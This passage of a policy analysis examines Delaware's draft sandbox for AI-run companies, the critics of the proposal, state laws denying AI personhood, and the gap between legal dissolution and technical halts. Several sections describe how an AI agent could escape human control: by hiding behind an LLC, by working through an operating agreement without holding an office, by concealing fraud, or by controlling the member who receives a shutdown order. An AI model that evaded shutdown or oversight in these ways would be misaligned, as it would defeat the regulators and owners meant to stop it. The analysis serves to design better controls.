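The sandbox would open within six months of enactment and close 30 months after it opened. Each participant would have 24 months to complete its test. The Act would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it.

These limits fit badly with the rule on unpaid tax, which copies the three-year period in the LLC statute. Suppose the bill becomes law on July 1, 2027, and an AIC forms that October. Its first $1,000 annual tax is due on June 1, 2028. If the three years run from that date, as they do for an LLC, the state would cancel the company's certificate on June 1, 2031, eleven months after the Act expired. On this reading, the rule could never take effect without an extension, because the first tax is always due at least five months after a company forms.

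The draft is worded more loosely than the LLC statute, and it could also mean that the state must cancel an AIC once it has missed three annual payments. The company in the example would miss its third payment on June 1, 2030, one month before the Act expired. An AIC formed in January 2028 would still avoid cancellation, because its first tax would not be due until 2029.

A quicker remedy makes this less serious. The Secretary of State could refer the matter to the Attorney General as soon as an AIC's tax is overdue, and the Attorney General could ask the court, on five days' notice, to bar the company from doing business until it paid. The Attorney General has to wait three months before seeking a similar order against an LLC. But an agent that kept $1,000 in the bank each June would never face either remedy.

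The draft is also unclear about what happens to an AIC that still exists when the Act expires. It gives AICs "perpetual duration", and the end of a test doesn't dissolve the company automatically. If the legislature did nothing, a court might have to decide whether the company still existed and which law governed its debts. A dissolved AIC can publish a notice that gives unknown creditors three years to sue, which is as long as the Act would last. One sentence could avoid most of these problems by dissolving every remaining AIC on a fixed date and keeping the rules on winding up in force until the last one had finished.

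The committee's final report could also come late, because it would be due up to six months after the last test ended, when the Act might already have expired. Patibanda-Sanchez told Spotlight Delaware that the aim was to move the AIC from the sandbox into permanent state law if the trial went well. Legislators might therefore have to vote on that move before seeing the full results.

### Supporters and critics

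Supporters point out that companies already let AI agents do business. Callahan, who chairs the sandbox subcommittee, said the investment bank Morgan Stanley was giving agents access to stock-trading platforms, and argued that nobody is clearly accountable when such transactions go wrong. Nay, the head of Norm Ai, argued in 2023 that the law of several states doesn't clearly prevent an agent from running a company with no human in charge. On this view, the AIC should be compared with an unsupervised LLC, and would be safer in almost every respect.

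The draft also limits who could be hurt by letting an AIC test its service only with a "counterparty", which it defines as an entity. An AIC could therefore sell software to a hospital but not to a patient. It would have to tell each customer that the test was temporary and where to complain. Delaware's criminal and consumer-protection laws would still apply. The committee could exempt a participant from other state rules, but the agency responsible for a rule could veto the exemption.

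These are good answers to the charge that Delaware would let AI companies do as they please, but they don't protect bystanders, who never become customers. Banking is the only type of business the draft excludes. When a Spotlight Delaware reporter asked Zeberkiewicz whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, he replied "fair enough" and added that he didn't think any company would try it.

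Christopher Bruner, a law professor at the University of Georgia, told WHYY that there was "no overarching regulatory plan" for the fallout from AI-run companies (*Legal experts question who’s liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*). The draft has no provision for verifying termination, which supports his criticism, but its rules on capital and dissolution amount to more of a plan than he acknowledges. Andrew Baker of UC Berkeley considered the liability shield too generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot. That objection depends heavily on how a court would read the member's duty to add capital. Ann Lipton doubts that other states would respect the shield, and her concern applies whichever way a court reads that duty.

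David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the idea "a solution in search of a problem". An LLC already offers limited liability, has a lower annual tax, and requires no application to a committee. The draft leaves the LLC statute unchanged, so a founder who wanted to escape human control would choose an LLC. The sandbox would mostly attract companies that were willing to be watched, and would miss the agents most in need of a shutdown. Delaware could still learn from the sandbox which controls work, and the legislature could later extend them to any LLC that an agent runs.

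Patibanda-Sanchez replied to critics that the state was "not trying to shield liability" but trying to define where it falls. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance center at the University of Delaware, told WHYY that Delaware would be irresponsible to ignore AI-run companies, given its lead in company formation.

That position also gives the state a financial interest. Company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of Delaware's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told a June meeting that a new type of company would be "really a huge benefit" to it. The same official would administer the sandbox and decide whether to shut a participant down. LoPucki predicted that competition for such fees would weaken regulation, though the company form Delaware has written is stricter than the one it already offers.

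Industry's role in the proposal is less clear. The investor Mark Cuban wrote on X in April that a state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a stablecoin, and Governor Matt Meyer answered "On it!" with a link to the sandbox initiative. The Delaware Department of State declined to tell WHYY whether it was paying Norm Ai or what written agreements the two had. Quinn noted that once the sandbox opened, its records would be exempt from the state's freedom of information law, so the public might not learn why an AIC had been suspended.

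James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, has taken up the same questions. His October 26 news release, carried by Targeted News Service, cites "Potential for Harm" and "Lack of Transparency" in its title. Comer asked Delaware for its safety assessments and details of industry involvement, and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter. The letter doesn't stop the state legislature from voting. How far the inquiry goes will depend partly on who leads the committee when a new Congress meets in January 2027.

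In late November 2026, the bill was still a draft and had not been introduced. Legislators are expected to take it up when they return in January. Because it would impose a tax and fees, it needs votes from three-fifths of the members of each house (25 of Delaware's 41 representatives and 13 of its 21 senators).

### Laws that deny AI personhood

Idaho's 2022 law denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and elements of the environment. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies from granting or recognizing legal personhood for AI, and its list also includes land, bodies of water, plants and the weather. These lists suggest that legislators were thinking at least as much about lawsuits on behalf of rivers and animals as about software that runs a business.

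Neither law would stop an agent that controls an LLC. If an agent uses a Utah LLC to rent a warehouse, the LLC signs the lease, owes the rent and can sue the landlord. No official has to recognize the agent as a person, so the law never applies.

Utah's law might cause some difficulty for a Delaware AIC, because the Delaware draft counts an AI agent as a "person" when it is a company's manager. A Utah judge could refuse to recognize that status but still enforce the AIC's contracts by treating the agent's output as the company's own act.

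Ohio's House Bill 469, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in September 2025, would deny AI systems legal personhood and bar them from owning property. It would also bar them from serving as a company's officer, director or manager, and would make any such appointment void. The bill went to the House Technology and Innovation Committee. It will lapse if it does not pass by December 31, 2026, when Ohio's two-year legislative session ends.

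A founder could avoid even this ban by using Bayern's technique, in which the operating agreement gives effect to the program's outputs without appointing the software to any position. A court might still treat this as management, but voiding an appointment doesn't dissolve the company or switch off the agent. The members would then run the LLC, and the only member might be another company that the agent controls. The founder could also form the LLC in Delaware, since the state of formation decides who may manage a company. The ban on owning property would have little effect, because the LLC is the owner.

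Ohio's approach would work best against companies that openly have an AI agent as their manager. If the agent Manfred were the official manager of Aineko LLC, which is reportedly registered in Ohio, the appointment would be void. An AIC must declare publicly that an AI agent manages it, so Ohio could easily identify one and refuse to let it register to do business there. A company that hid its agent would be harder to catch, and the ban would give founders another reason to hide it.

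Prohibitions on particular activities are easier to enforce. According to Morrison Foerster, a Delaware law that took effect on April 23, 2026, bars nonhuman entities, including AI agents, from holding licenses as nurses or physicians. A licensing board examines every applicant, so it doesn't have to discover who controls a company. An AI-run company might still employ a licensed human doctor, but the board could discipline that doctor, whose career would be at risk.

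A law aimed at control itself would need to set requirements for every LLC rather than bar software from certain roles. It could require each company to name a human with the power to stop its software and dissolve the company, forbid the operating agreement to remove that power, and dissolve the company if the position stayed vacant. Founders could still lie or form their companies elsewhere, but a bank or cloud host could ask any company for the person's name and refuse to deal with one that had none.

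### Legal orders and technical halts

Developers can stop software much faster than a state can dissolve a company. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The table compares that time with how long the legal routes take.

| Action | Time needed | What it stops directly |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's halt order | Up to 35 seconds | Output from a model in one of OpenAI's jobs |
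| Administrator's order to dissolve an AIC (draft) | Immediate, once there are reasonable grounds | The AIC's right to do anything except wind up |
| Court order against an AIC with overdue tax (draft) | Five days' notice, plus the judge's decision | The AIC's right to do business |
| Court-ordered dissolution of a company that never responded | About six weeks, for Source of Wisdom LLC in New York | The company's right to do anything except wind up |
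| Cancellation of an LLC for unpaid tax | Three years | The company's legal existence |

An agent that places one fraudulent order every second could place 35 more before a halt like OpenAI's took effect, 432,000 during five days' notice, and about 3.6 million in six weeks, roughly the time the New York case took.

The comparison makes the technical control look better than it is in some ways. OpenAI's system covers jobs the company runs itself, and it can't reach a copy on a stranger's server or a model that someone has downloaded. The 35 seconds also start only when someone gives the order. If an agent hides a fraud for three months, stopping it quickly makes little difference to the total loss. Winding up is also designed to return customers' money and appoint someone to pay the debts, which stopping an agent doesn't do.

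The administrator's order in the Delaware draft would take legal effect immediately, but several people would have to act before the software stopped. Someone would have to notice the problem and report it. The administrator would then have to decide there are reasonable grounds and contact the member, who would have to find an employee who knows how to turn the agent off. If the problem arose on a Friday night, the agent might run until Monday.

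The bill could shorten the last part of that sequence by requiring each participant to stop its agent within, say, one minute of an order, at any hour. Large developers evidently have the technology for this, and a small company could get a similar result from a model supplier that agreed to cut the agent off when the administrator asked. The supplier's agreement would matter most in a case like Delta and Echo, where an order to the member would go to a company the agent runs.
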